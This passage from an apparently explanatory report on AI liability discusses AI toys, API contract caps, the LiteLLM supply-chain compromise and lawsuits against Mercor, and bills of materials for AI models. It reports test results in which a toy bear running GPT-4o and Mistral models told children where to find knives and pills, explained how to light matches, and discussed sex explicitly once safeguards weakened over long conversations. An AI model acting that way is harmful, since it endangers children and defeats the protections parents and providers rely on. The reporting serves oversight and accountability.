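|---|---|---|
| Finding dangerous objects | GPT-4o | Described where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags |
| Lighting a match | Mistral Large | Explained it step by step, while warning that matches are for grown-ups |
| Adult topics in short conversations | Not specified | Gave some information, then tried to change the subject |
| Adult topics in long conversations | GPT-4o | Discussed sex in explicit detail and brought up new sexual topics itself |

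The researchers raised the subject of sex first and in some conversations kept returning to it. They accept that a child is unlikely to ask the same questions. The toys also sometimes answered the same question differently, so the tests don't show how often Kumma would go wrong in an ordinary home. But parents would not expect a teddy bear to have these conversations, even if someone kept prompting it.

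Both companies could have done more. The other two toys avoided adult topics better than Kumma did. Curio's talking rocket, Grok, refused to discuss many of them even in long conversations. The robot Miko 3 remembered a few prompts at most, so its conversations had little chance to drift. Curio's privacy policy lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, so the rocket may have used the same supplier as Kumma. This suggests a more careful toymaker could have made Kumma safer without changing its model.

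However, FoloToy did not create the weakness in long conversations. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". FoloToy could have responded by keeping conversations short, and OpenAI could have asked what FoloToy was doing about the problem.

The choice of models would have complicated any lawsuit. If a child had followed the bear's instructions and started a fire, OpenAI could have pointed out that the most detailed instructions came from Mistral's model. The family would have needed to know which model the bear was using that day.

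### How OpenAI enforced its rules

Before the report came out, OpenAI referred PIRG to its usage policies, which require companies using its models to "keep minors safe" and not to expose them to unsuitable sexual or violent content. It also told PIRG that it monitors its services for violations. But it acted against FoloToy only after PIRG's report, suspending the company a day later, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) quotes OpenAI saying that FoloToy had violated its policies.

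FoloToy stopped selling the bear, but Engadget's *FoloToy's AI teddy bear is back on sale* reported its return about a week later, with what the company described as stronger protections for children. When PIRG retested the bear in December 2025, it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual fetishes. In the group's 2026 tests, it cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Another toy, the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year in a row, although its maker had promised a review.

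It is less clear whether the suspension lasted. Landymore reported in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that FoloToy seemed to have its access back. But in March 2026 OpenAI told PIRG that it was still blocking the company, while FoloToy advertised a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.1. Landymore suggests in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that FoloToy might have advertised a model it did not use, opened an account under another name, or run one of OpenAI's open-weight models. Parents had no way to tell which explanation was true.

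Suspension is a powerful sanction because the provider doesn't need a court order and the customer's product may stop working within minutes. But it doesn't compensate anyone, and it affects people who have done nothing wrong. If an API provider suspended the triage company's access, every clinic would lose the assistant at once. A careful integrator would therefore ask for notice and time to fix the problem before any non-emergency suspension, and would make sure nurses could work without the assistant.

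### What API providers ask new customers

PIRG then tested how easily a toymaker could get access to a model. Landymore reports that the group signed up as a developer with five providers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers wanted to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each time.

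The result suggests that providers' checks had improved little since Cobbe and colleagues' 2023 paper. But PIRG tested only the sign-up process, and a provider might still notice a toy later from the conversations passing through its servers. OpenAI says it runs classifiers on this traffic, which are programs that look for harmful use.

The rules also differ between a provider's own chatbot and its customers' products. OpenAI doesn't let children under 13 use ChatGPT, but it lets toymakers build products for them. Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use Google's Gemini. *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* reports more than two dozen toys advertised as running on leading companies' models. Some of these claims may be false, since a famous model helps to sell a toy, but providers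 could start enforcing their rules by searching online shops for toys that claim to use their models.

In November 2026, New York's governor signed a five-year moratorium on making and distributing toys that let children talk to AI chatbots, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation (Giella, 2026, *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York*). The ban takes effect about the end of February 2027, according to *New York bans AI chatbot toys for five years* (2026). A toymaker would then break the law by selling such a toy in the state, even if its responses were harmless and regardless of what its API contract allowed.

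### What the standard terms contain

OpenAI's *Business Terms* allow customers to build the API into their own products. They also make the usage policies part of the contract, so a customer that breaks a policy breaches the contract. Under OpenAI's Services Agreement, the customer is also responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what people do through its product. FoloToy's users were small children, and the triage company's users are nurses.

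The duty to "keep minors safe" goes further than a list of banned uses because it requires the toymaker to achieve a result. If the model's safeguards fail and a child hears something unsuitable, the toymaker may be in breach even if it used the model as the provider intended. FoloToy could have argued that GPT-4o's safeguards failed in long conversations, but it would still have needed OpenAI's cooperation to regain access.

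The table compares clauses from OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms. Several of them come from ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms.

| Clause | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Services Agreement of May 2025, Service Terms of 13 November 2026 | Commercial Terms effective 17 June 2025 |
| Customer's responsibility | All activity under its account, including by users of its product | Claims over its own data or its breaches of policy |
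| Provider's indemnity | Intellectual property claims, including over the model's output | Intellectual property claims |
| Excluded losses | Indirect and consequential losses | The same, including lost profits and revenue |
| Liability cap | Payments over the past 12 months, or $100 if that is more | Fees paid in the past 12 months |
| Exceptions to the cap | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities, the customer's unpaid fees | In a separate clause |
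| Changes and suspension | Customer can leave over some updates, but not updates to test features | Anthropic can suspend access without liability and raise prices 30 days after posting them |

ConductAtlas also lists a cap in the terms of Google AI Studio, through which many small developers use Gemini. Such standard terms usually also disclaim warranties, so the provider doesn't promise that the model's answers will be accurate or suitable for a particular job. If the triage company complains that the model misses unusual heart attacks, the provider can reply that it never promised the model would catch them.

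Under OpenAI's rule on updates, the customer can cancel the contract but can't keep the old model. The triage company might have spent months testing a version that the provider then replaces. It could leave and spend months more testing another supplier's model, or carry on with a model it has not tested. For a medical product, the right to keep one version for a fixed period would be much more useful than the right to cancel.

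Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make an Irish company the contracting party for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. A European integrator therefore has a supplier within the EU to sue, which may save time and money but doesn't raise the liability cap.

### Why providers cover copyright claims but not injuries

An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's losses from certain claims. Suppose a publisher sues the triage company for copyright infringement because the assistant has reproduced pages of a medical textbook. OpenAI's *Service terms* would normally require OpenAI to cover the company's losses, unless the company or its users knew, or should have known, about the infringement.

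These indemnities often also exclude output that the customer has modified or combined with other products. This exclusion could matter a great deal to an integrator, whose business is to combine a model with other software. If a court read it broadly, the indemnity would cover a person who copies text straight from the model but not a company that sells a finished product. It would make more sense to apply the exclusion only if the combination caused the infringement.

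According to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, IBM and Adobe had all made these promises before Anthropic did near the end of 2023. Anthropic's version excluded certain claims over the customer's prompts, uses that broke its rules, and wilful misconduct or violations of law. Users of free products generally got no such protection.

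Providers could reasonably offer this because the risk comes largely from their own decisions about training data, and the same lawsuit could affect thousands of customers. Large companies might also have refused to buy the models without it. An injury depends more on the product and the setting, which the provider doesn't control. But a model's blind spot for unusual heart attacks can also come from the training data, in which case the provider could be as responsible as the publisher for the patient's lawsuit. The difference in treatment probably reflects what large customers asked for as much as who controls the risk.

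Customers also make promises to the provider. As ConductAtlas explains, Anthropic's customers agree to cover claims against Anthropic that arise from their data or their breaches of its policies. If FoloToy had made a similar promise and a family had sued the model's provider, the provider could have asked FoloToy to pay its legal fees and any damages, though a small toymaker might not have had the money.

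### How a €900,000 award meets a €60,000 cap

Suppose the triage company has paid the patient the €900,000 the court awarded and now wants to recover money from the API provider, whose model missed the heart attack. The contract limits the provider's liability to twelve months' fees, which came to €60,000 over the past year.

If the cap applies to this claim, the company recovers at most €60,000 and bears the other €840,000, which equals fourteen years of API fees. Without the cap, the company could recover €600,000 if a court held the provider two thirds responsible, so in that case the clause costs it €540,000.

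The integrator might not recover even the €60,000. The clause that ConductAtlas quotes from Anthropic's terms excludes consequential and indirect losses and applies the cap to whatever remains. The provider could argue that money paid to an injured patient is an indirect loss, and if that argument succeeded, the integrator would recover nothing. The integrator would answer that compensating patients is the most direct result of a medical product that fails. Courts in different countries distinguish direct from indirect losses differently.

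The company would also have to check which twelve months count. Anthropic's clause refers to fees paid "in the previous 12 months" but doesn't say from what date to count back. A patient's lawsuit can take years, and by then the triage company may have switched to another supplier. On the least favourable reading, it would have paid no fees in the relevant year and could recover nothing. The video company Synthesia avoids this problem in a clause that ConductAtlas also quotes, by counting the twelve months before the event that led to the claim. But under that wording, an integrator whose product launched two months before the event, and who had paid €10,000 in fees since then, could recover only €10,000.

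OpenAI's cap also applies to all claims together, so it doesn't grow with the number of victims. If the same fault injured two patients and each received €900,000, the triage company would owe €1.8 million and still recover no more than €60,000.

A company might try to avoid the cap by seeking recourse under product liability law instead of the contract. It could argue that two companies liable to the same patient have to share the cost, whether or not they have a contract with each other. But Anthropic's clause covers damages "arising out of or related to" the terms, which is broad enough to include most claims about the model's performance. The result may depend on the country.

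Anthropic's clause caps "the liability of each party", so it matters which company the patient collects from. The table assumes that both companies are liable to the patient, that a court would hold the provider two thirds responsible, and that the same cap protects both companies.

| Who pays the patient, and what the contract does | Integrator bears | API provider bears |
|---|---|---|
| Integrator pays, and the cap applies | €840,000 | €60,000 |
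| Integrator pays, and an exception lifts the cap | €300,000 | €600,000 |
| API provider pays, and the cap applies | €60,000 | €840,000 |
| API provider pays, and the integrator owes it an uncapped indemnity | €900,000 | Nothing |

The third row seems to favor the integrator, because the provider has the same trouble recovering its money. A patient with good evidence against the model may well sue the provider, which has more money. The fourth row shows how the provider can pass the loss to the integrator. OpenAI's cap does not apply to indemnities. If the contract also requires the customer to cover claims caused by its breaches of policy, and the provider can show that triage was a forbidden use, the integrator could owe the whole award. The provider might not succeed if its own model was the main cause, because courts are often reluctant to read an indemnity as covering the protected party's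 own fault unless it clearly says so.

### What could lift the cap

Only one of the exceptions that ConductAtlas records for OpenAI is likely to help a customer in a case like this.

That exception covers gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Gross negligence means carelessness far more serious than an ordinary mistake, although courts define it differently. Failing to test a general-purpose model on unusual heart attacks is unlikely to qualify. The integrator would have a much better case if the provider's tests had shown that the model often missed such heart attacks and the provider's sales staff had still recommended it for emergency triage. Hiding those results after the integrator asked for them could be wilful misconduct.

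The patient's win under strict liability doesn't help the integrator prove any of this, because the court may never have considered whether anyone was careless. The documents that suppliers must provide under Article 25 of the AI Act may help. If the provider concealed a known failure, the integrator would have a stronger case for lifting the cap on the provider's liability, but if the provider disclosed it, the integrator would have been warned.

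The exception for indemnities doesn't help an integrator with injury claims, because the provider's indemnity covers intellectual property. The integrator could recover the full cost of a claim over a copied textbook, but not of a claim over a missed heart attack. The third exception covers the customer's unpaid fees, so it benefits only the provider.

A court may also refuse to apply the cap because it is unfair. EU law on unfair contract terms mainly protects consumers, and the triage company isn't one, but some countries also protect businesses. In English law, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets a court reject a cap in a company's standard terms if it is unreasonable. The court can consider each side's bargaining power, the supplier's resources to meet the liability, and whether the supplier could have insured itself. A triage company that clicked "accept" on a large provider's terms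 would have a respectable argument on all of these. The Act also prevents a company from limiting liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence, but that rule mainly protects injured people, and the triage company's loss is financial.

German courts also review standard terms between businesses and are strict about caps that cover gross negligence or a contract's most important duties. But the integrator may not be able to rely on either country's law, because API contracts usually specify which law applies and providers have little reason to choose one that makes their caps easier to defeat.

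### Negotiating a better contract

Most small customers create an account, accept the terms and start paying without negotiating these clauses. Larger buyers can get their own contracts, and OpenAI has a separate version of its terms for US federal agencies. A hospital group that plans to spend millions can ask for a higher cap on injury claims, notice before the model changes and a promise to supply evidence after an incident. The triage company can ask for the same terms, but it has little bargaining power at €60,000 a year.

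The triage company could get some of this indirectly. If a large hospital group refused to buy an assistant without a better contract behind it, the company could take that demand to its API provider or a rival. It could also buy the model through a cloud company that already supplies hospitals and may offer different terms. The liability cap in that contract might still be low, and the triage company would then have no direct contractual claim against the model's developer.

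The triage company can also limit what clinics recover from it, and it will probably want to. If it has promised clinics unlimited compensation but the provider's liability is capped at €60,000, the triage company must pay for any losses above that cap itself.

Good records are the cheapest protection for an integrator with little bargaining power. It should save the version of the terms it accepted, because providers post revised terms in the same place. It should also tell the provider in writing that the product will help rank emergency patients. The provider may then refuse to supply it. If the provider agrees, arguing later that it didn't know about the use or that its policies ruled it out will be much harder.

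### What insurance would pay

Liability insurance can protect the integrator from losses above the cap. Suppose the triage company's policy covers injury claims up to €1 million, and the company pays the first €25,000 itself. The insurer pays the patient the remaining €875,000.

An insurer that has paid a claim can usually take over its customer's rights against other companies. Here, the insurer could pursue the API provider, but it would normally face the same cap. Even if it recovered and kept the full €60,000, the award would cost it €815,000. An insurer that understood this would charge the triage company more than it would charge a company whose supplier had accepted a higher limit. The triage company would then pay for the cap through a higher premium instead of a single very large bill.

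The integrator needs to check that its policy covers this kind of accident. General liability policies cover injuries but often exclude mistakes in professional or technical services, while policies for software companies cover those mistakes but often exclude injuries. A wrong triage rating that injures someone involves both, so each insurer could say the other should pay. A generative AI exclusion could also remove the cover from an otherwise suitable policy of either type. The integrator would then again have to pay the €840,000 itself, which could bankrupt a company that spends €60,000 a year on its main component.

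This insurance also matters to the patient, because it may be the only substantial source of money apart from the clinic if the integrator is bankrupt and its own prompt caused the mistake. The API provider should also want the integrator to be insured, because the provider is less likely to have to pay the whole award if the integrator is solvent.

### The providers' case for caps

API providers have good reasons to cap their liability. They sell the same model to thousands of customers at a low price, and they may not know whether a customer is writing advertisements or sorting emergency patients. The customer decides what to build, how to test it and what to charge. If the triage company earns €2 million from a product that cost €60,000 in API fees, it is reasonable for the company to carry much of the risk.

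Unlimited liability would also raise prices. Suppose one triage customer in a hundred causes a €900,000 award each year, and the provider has to bear two thirds of it. The expected cost is €6,000 per customer, or a tenth of the €60,000 fee. If one in ten did, the expected cost would equal the entire fee. A provider that couldn't tell the triage company from a recipe app would have to charge both more, so makers of harmless products would pay for other companies' accidents. Otherwise, the provider would have to stop serving small customers it hadn't checked.

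The argument is weaker when the provider could easily have found out about the use. Anthropic's sign-up form asks whether a product is for children, and a provider could just as easily ask whether it is for patients. If the customer answered falsely, the provider would at least have a good reason to refuse to pay. R.J. Cross of PIRG similarly complained in Daily Voice that AI companies leave "unvetted third parties" to make their technology safe for children.

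Providers could use the answers to set different prices. The recipe app could keep the standard contract with its low cap. A triage company could pay more for a model version that stays the same for two years, the model's results on medical tests and a cap of €1 million for injuries. The provider could buy insurance for that group of customers and refuse those with poor testing. It would also have a financial reason to fix the model's blind spot for heart attacks. A €60,000 cap largely removes that reason, except where patients sue the provider directly. Some small integrators might be unable to afford the more expensive contract. But if a triage product is profitable only because its main supplier pays almost nothing when the product fails, the clinics are probably paying too little for it.

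## The LiteLLM compromise: a poisoned library and the lawsuits against Mercor

As a paying customer, the triage company can at least ask its API provider for a better contract. But it gets most of the software libraries in its product for free, and their makers usually make no promises about them. In March 2026, criminals put malware into one such library, LiteLLM. Mercor, which supplies training data to large AI labs, used LiteLLM, and thieves took personal data about Mercor's contractors. The contractors have sued Mercor, and one of the lawsuits also names LiteLLM's maker and Delve, the firm that handled its security certificates.

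### Why LiteLLM holds valuable keys

API providers don't all accept requests in the same format. LiteLLM, made by the start-up BerriAI, lets an application send requests in one format and passes them on to any of more than a hundred models. The triage company could use it to switch suppliers quickly if its API provider suspended its account.

For this to work, LiteLLM needs each provider's API key, a secret code that identifies the paying customer. It also often runs on computers that hold passwords for databases and cloud servers. A thief could use the triage company's API keys to run models at the company's expense, or use its database password to read patients' records.

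LiteLLM's MIT licence lets anyone use the software for free and disclaims liability. According to pepy.tech's *litellm*, people and automated systems downloaded it 114 million times in the 30 days to 5 December 2026. The number of users is much smaller because many companies' systems download the library again each time they build a product.

### How the malware reached Mercor

The attack began with Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security that checks software for security weaknesses. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that an attacker stole a credential from the Trivy project in late February. Aqua replaced its credentials, but not completely, and on 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. BerriAI used Trivy to check its software and installed the latest version automatically.

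The malicious version of Trivy exposed the token that BerriAI used to publish LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public website for Python software. On 24 March the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. The security firm CloudSEK said BerriAI's build system had published them, but LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) said the attackers appeared to have bypassed that system and uploaded them directly. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also describes a stolen token, so the direct upload is more likely. The malicious code was never in LiteLLM's public source code, so customers could not have found it by reading that code.

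The malware copied passwords and keys from computers that had these versions installed. Some of the computers' owners had never chosen to install LiteLLM; other AI tools had installed it automatically. According to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, the attack became visible only because a bug made the malware start endless copies of itself.

Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to produce training data, disclosed its breach on 31 March. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup* (Nolan, 2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies Mercor works with. The compliance website ComplianceHub reports that the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data from Mercor, including a user database, source code, video interviews and passports.

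In June, Mercor told contractors in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that it had completed its investigation, and it blamed the breach on malware in LiteLLM. The notice wrongly called LiteLLM a "code scanning tool", a description that fits Trivy.

### What the published figures count

| | Published figures | Best reading |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the malicious releases | 24 March or 27 March | 24 March |
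| Time they were available | 40 minutes (LiteLLM), 46 minutes (FutureSearch), 2 hours 32 minutes (PyPI) | About two and a half hours |
| Downloads | 46,996 (FutureSearch), over 119,000 (PyPI) | Over 119,000, since the lower figure covers only 46 minutes |
| Organisations | More than 2,500 (CloudSEK) | Those whose credentials may have leaked, mostly through Trivy |
| "Pipelines" | About 434,000 (CloudSEK) | Files that the attackers captured |

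The later date probably comes from a different attack. Datadog Security Labs reports that the same campaign reached LiteLLM on 24 March and Telnyx, a Python library for telephone services, on 27 March.

PyPI says the malicious versions were available for two and a half hours. This is the most convincing figure, because PyPI removed them and its download count is consistent with that duration. Its count of 119,000 downloads works out at about 780 a minute over two and a half hours, but almost 3,000 a minute over 40 minutes, far above LiteLLM's normal total of about 1,700. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of victims, though, because one company's systems may have downloaded LiteLLM hundreds of times, and the first malicious version did nothing unless the user ran a particular part of the library.

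The August figures come from a dataset that CloudSEK built from files stolen during the campaign. CloudSEK told The Hacker News (2026) that each of the 434,000 files corresponds roughly to one job run by a pipeline, an automated system that builds and tests software. A single pipeline could therefore account for many files, although news reports described the files as pipelines. The 2,500 organisations are those that CloudSEK could link to the files. An organisation's presence on the list doesn't prove that anyone used its credentials.

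Most of the organisations probably weren't first exposed through LiteLLM. SOCRadar studied the records of 2,188 organisations and found that 2,085 of them (95%) had appeared in the data before 24 March, the day of the LiteLLM releases. Their first exposure must have come from an earlier part of the campaign, and the timing suggests it was Trivy. The other 103 first appeared on the day of the releases. Some of the 2,085 may also have installed LiteLLM, so we can't determine from the dataset how many organisations LiteLLM exposed.

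### What the contractors allege

Contractors filed at least four lawsuits against Mercor in federal court in northern California during April, according to HR Dive. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* reported at least seven lawsuits against the company by 23 April. The claims include negligence, invasion of privacy and breach of an implied contract, according to SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits*.

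One of the California cases, *Gill v. Mercor*, proposes a class of more than 40,000 people. *White and Beltran v. Mercor* in Texas reaches furthest up the supply chain of any of the lawsuits, because its defendants also include BerriAI, Delve and ten unidentified AI companies. The table follows ComplianceHub's summary of the two complaints.

| Defendant | Alleged wrongdoing | Response |
|---|---|---|
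| Mercor | Lacked basic security, such as encryption and limits on access (*Gill*). Took screenshots of contractors' screens and supplied them to AI companies (*White and Beltran*) | Confirmed the breach, declined to comment on the lawsuits |
| BerriAI | Lost control of its publishing credentials, and displayed Delve's certificates as evidence of strong security | Replaced its credentials and rebuilt its release system, but does not appear to have answered the lawsuit publicly |
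| Delve | Fabricated at least 494 compliance reports, with auditors' conclusions written before customers supplied any evidence | Does not appear to have answered the lawsuit publicly |
| Unidentified AI companies | Used data that they knew or should have known came from surveillance | Not yet identified |

ComplianceHub's list of defendants doesn't include Aqua, although the attack came through Aqua's scanner. Perhaps the contractors' lawyers decided Aqua was too indirectly connected to their clients. BerriAI has good reason to mention Aqua in its defence.

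No court appears to have ruled on the contractors' main claims by early December 2026. ClaimsHero, a law firm looking for clients, says that Mercor's agreement with its contractors requires them to take disputes to private arbitration. Mercor has already asked for arbitration in a separate Texas case about workers' employment status (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). If courts order arbitration in the breach cases, each contractor would have to bring a separate claim against Mercor. BerriAI and Delve didn't sign the agreement and would find it harder to rely on it, so these upstream companies could become the main defendants in open court.

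The lawsuits may cost Mercor less than its customers' reaction. ComplianceHub cites a survey in which typical data breach settlements were $1 to $5 per person. For 40,000 people, that would be $40,000 to $200,000. A settlement could be much higher because passports and video interviews are more sensitive than the data in most breaches, but Mercor was reportedly on course for more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely, and some contractors may have lost work as a result.

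### The criminal case

In August 2026 Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, with a combined 14 offences. Martin (2026), in *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*, reports that police allege both were "principal participants" in TeamPCP. Otto (2026), in *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged*, reports that the charges cover the group's wider activities, which compromised over 1,000 organisations. Neither man has been convicted in the case.

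Convicting the thieves would probably do little to help Mercor's contractors, because data thieves rarely have enough money to compensate every victim. So the contractors have good reason to sue companies that failed to stop the theft, even though the thieves are far more to blame.

### What care a company owes over a free component

Mercor can argue that it installed a popular library from the usual place, and that the criminals had already breached the library's maker. Many companies were no more careful. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended directly on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions. PyPI estimates that between 40% and 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was latest.

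But following common practice is not a complete defence to negligence. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, tugs without working radios missed a storm forecast and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution.

PyPI recommends two inexpensive precautions. A company can use a lock file, which makes its computers install only the exact versions it has already chosen. It can also delay installing any new release for a few days, so that other people have time to discover malware. Either precaution would normally have kept out the malicious versions of LiteLLM. BerriAI itself locked the component versions in its official ready-to-run package, and customers who used that package in March were safe.

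Mercor does not appear to have explained publicly how it installed a malicious version of LiteLLM. If its systems fetched the latest release automatically, on computers with access to passports and Social Security numbers, the contractors have a strong argument that it was careless. If the malware arrived through another company's product, Mercor has a better defence, though it could have locked the versions of everything it installed.

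Waiting to update also has risks, because new releases often fix weaknesses that criminals already know about. PyPI therefore advises companies to check for known weaknesses and install the fixes for them without the usual delay. A company might reasonably wait three days before installing routine updates, but install urgent fixes as soon as somebody has checked them. A court should not treat every delayed or quick update as careless.

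The care a company owes should also depend on what the component can access. The triage company could reasonably spend little time on a charting library. LiteLLM deserves much more attention because it handles API keys. The company could run it on a separate server, give it keys with low spending limits, and keep the password for patients' records somewhere else. These steps would reduce the damage even if the company could not detect the malware.

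For the same reason, the contractors' claims about Mercor's other security may be stronger than a claim about the update itself. The contractors still have to show that better security would have prevented the theft, and some of the precautions listed in *Gill* are much more likely to have done so than others. Requiring a second proof of identity from staff might not stop a thief who has stolen a key that programs use without logging in, and encryption doesn't help if the thief can also decrypt the data. Limits on access would be much more useful, and monitoring might have detected someone copying four terabytes.

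### Whether LiteLLM's maker was careful enough

The MIT licence gives BerriAI some protection against its users, but Mercor's contractors, like the triage patient, never accepted any such terms. They would have to show that BerriAI owed them a duty of care, and American courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence. (The EU's Product Liability Directive wouldn't help with this sort of harm either, because it covers the destruction or corruption of data but not its theft.)

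BerriAI made much the same mistake as its customers, because it installed Trivy without pinning it to a specific version. It can say that it was using a respected security tool for a sensible purpose, which is a fairly good defence for the March attack but would be much weaker for a second one.

On 21 October 2026 an attacker published another malicious version of LiteLLM. According to the company's own account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), an employee had accidentally published the master key to an internal tool in May. The company quickly removed the key from public view and noted that it needed to be revoked, but never revoked it. In October the attacker used the key to reach a token with full control over LiteLLM's repositories.

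LiteLLM normally required approval from an account locked to a device in its office before it published a release. That week, to publish more often, it had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers approve a release. The attacker used two engineers' stolen accounts. Wang points out that the attacker had enough access to remove the rule anyway, so relaxing it may have made little difference. The failure to revoke the key is harder to excuse, especially since the March attack had resulted from Aqua not fully replacing its credentials.

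*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports about 49,000 downloads of the October version. Within about four and a half hours of its release, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon cloud credentials could reach, so changing passwords every few months would not have helped. As of late October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to this version.

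FutureSearch argued that LiteLLM could have prevented the March attack with PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which accepts releases only from a project's official release system. LiteLLM adopted it, but the October attacker took over that release system. A signature or similar check can confirm where a release came from, but not that it is safe. Waiting three days before installing a new release would have protected users in October too, because PyPI froze the malicious version in under two hours.

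It seems fair to expect this level of care from BerriAI, a company with investors and paying customers. It would be much harder to justify making an unpaid volunteer liable to every contractor of every company that installs their library. A volunteer can't choose who installs the software, charge for the risk or buy insurance against it. Companies that earn money from a free component are better placed to check it or pay someone to maintain it.

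### Whether a certifier owes anything to people further down

BerriAI obtained SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications through Delve. A SOC 2 report should contain an independent auditor's findings on how a company protects its customers' data, and ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. According to *White and Beltran*, Delve faked the evidence for such certifications, including records of board meetings and security tests that never took place. After the breach, BerriAI dropped Delve and said it would get new certificates through another firm. The complaint treats this as an implicit admission that the old ones were inadequate, but a company might well leave a discredited supplier even if its own certificates were sound.

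If BerriAI didn't know that the reports were false, it could sue Delve for breach of contract. Mercor wasn't a Delve customer, but it could argue that BerriAI displayed the certificates so that companies like Mercor would trust LiteLLM. Mercor would have to show that it relied on the certificates, and programmers often install a free library without looking at its maker's certificates.

The contractors have a harder case to make because they probably never saw the certificates and may never have heard of LiteLLM. American courts have dealt with similar claims against accountants. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly approved the books of an insolvent company, and a lender lost money. New York's highest court refused to hold them liable to the lender for negligence, because one mistake could then expose accountants to unlimited claims from people they didn't know about.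 It did let the lender pursue a fraud claim. Many courts now also allow negligence claims by a limited group of people who the accountant knew would receive the report.

A fraud claim fits the allegations against Delve better, since *White and Beltran* accuses it of making up evidence. But fraud claims normally require the victim to have relied on the false statement. The contractors would have to prove that Mercor relied on the certificates, and then persuade the court that Mercor's reliance was enough.

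They must also show that an honest audit would have made a difference. An auditor might have told BerriAI to protect its publishing token better or to pin Trivy to a specific version. But many honestly audited companies also installed LiteLLM or Trivy automatically. The certificates may also have covered only BerriAI's hosted service, which the March attack did not affect.

A patient would have a better claim than the contractors if a false certificate led to a physical injury. Suppose a certifier carelessly confirms that the triage assistant's developer tested its model on unusual heart attacks when it never did, and the integrator relies on this and skips its own tests. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, someone who carelessly gives false information can be liable for physical harm to third parties they should expect it to endanger, even if, like the patient, those people never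 saw the information.

European courts faced this question after a French manufacturer secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The German firm TÜV Rheinland had certified the manufacturer's quality system. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that the certifier's liability to patients was mainly a matter for national law. French appeal courts later held TÜV Rheinland liable for failing to check properly, although the manufacturer had deceived it too.

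Certifiers can reasonably object that, under broad liability, a single careless audit could cost them far more than the fee if Delve's customers each had thousands of users, and each user had thousands of contractors. Honest auditors would charge much more, and small suppliers might go without an audit. But the company that wants a certificate also pays for it, which gives the certifier a financial reason to be lenient, and possible claims from people who depend on the certificate would counter that.

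A certifier that invents evidence should be liable to anyone it could expect the false certificate to harm, since it can avoid that liability by doing the audit. For honest mistakes that cause only financial loss, it makes more sense to limit claims to the certified company and the customers who were meant to rely on the report. Those customers can partly protect themselves. ComplianceHub advises them to read the full audit report instead of trusting a badge on a website, confirm the auditor's accreditation, and check which controls the auditor tested and over what period.

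## Bills of materials for AI models: recording what a system is made of

An audit report on a supplier helps only companies that know they use the supplier's product. Some of LiteLLM's users didn't know they were using it, because other tools had installed it. Software developers have a partial remedy, the software bill of materials (SBOM), which is a machine-readable list of a program's components. Governments and standards bodies are now extending SBOMs to cover AI models.

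### How an ordinary bill works

In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from about a dozen other countries updated their guidance on software bills of materials, which list the components of a piece of software. Under CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), each entry gives a component's name, version, producer and licence, and an identifier that a computer can look up in databases of known weaknesses. It also includes a hash, a short code calculated from the component's file that changes if even one character of the file changes. The bill should cover every component, including those inside other components.

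Suppose researchers discover that one version of an image library is dangerous. A hospital with bills of materials for all its software can search them and list the affected products within minutes. If the library appears in none of them, the hospital can stop looking. Without them, it has to ask every vendor, and some won't know either.

The bill has to be current for this to work, so CISA recommends a new one with every release. If information is missing, the bill's author should state whether they don't know it or are withholding it. A bill may leave out the tools used to build the product, such as the scanner through which the attack on LiteLLM began.

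### What a model adds

Since nobody can learn what a model does by reading its weights, a buyer needs to know how the developer produced them. A bill for an AI product therefore needs several more entries:

- the weights, with their version and hash
- the base model, if somebody fine-tuned it
- the training data and their origin
- the fine-tuning steps
- the evaluations, and which version of the model the testers used
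- the licences of the model and its data, which may conflict
- any hosted services that the product calls

The idea dates back to at least 2023. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) quotes a CISA statement from that year that AI models and their data belong in software bills of materials.

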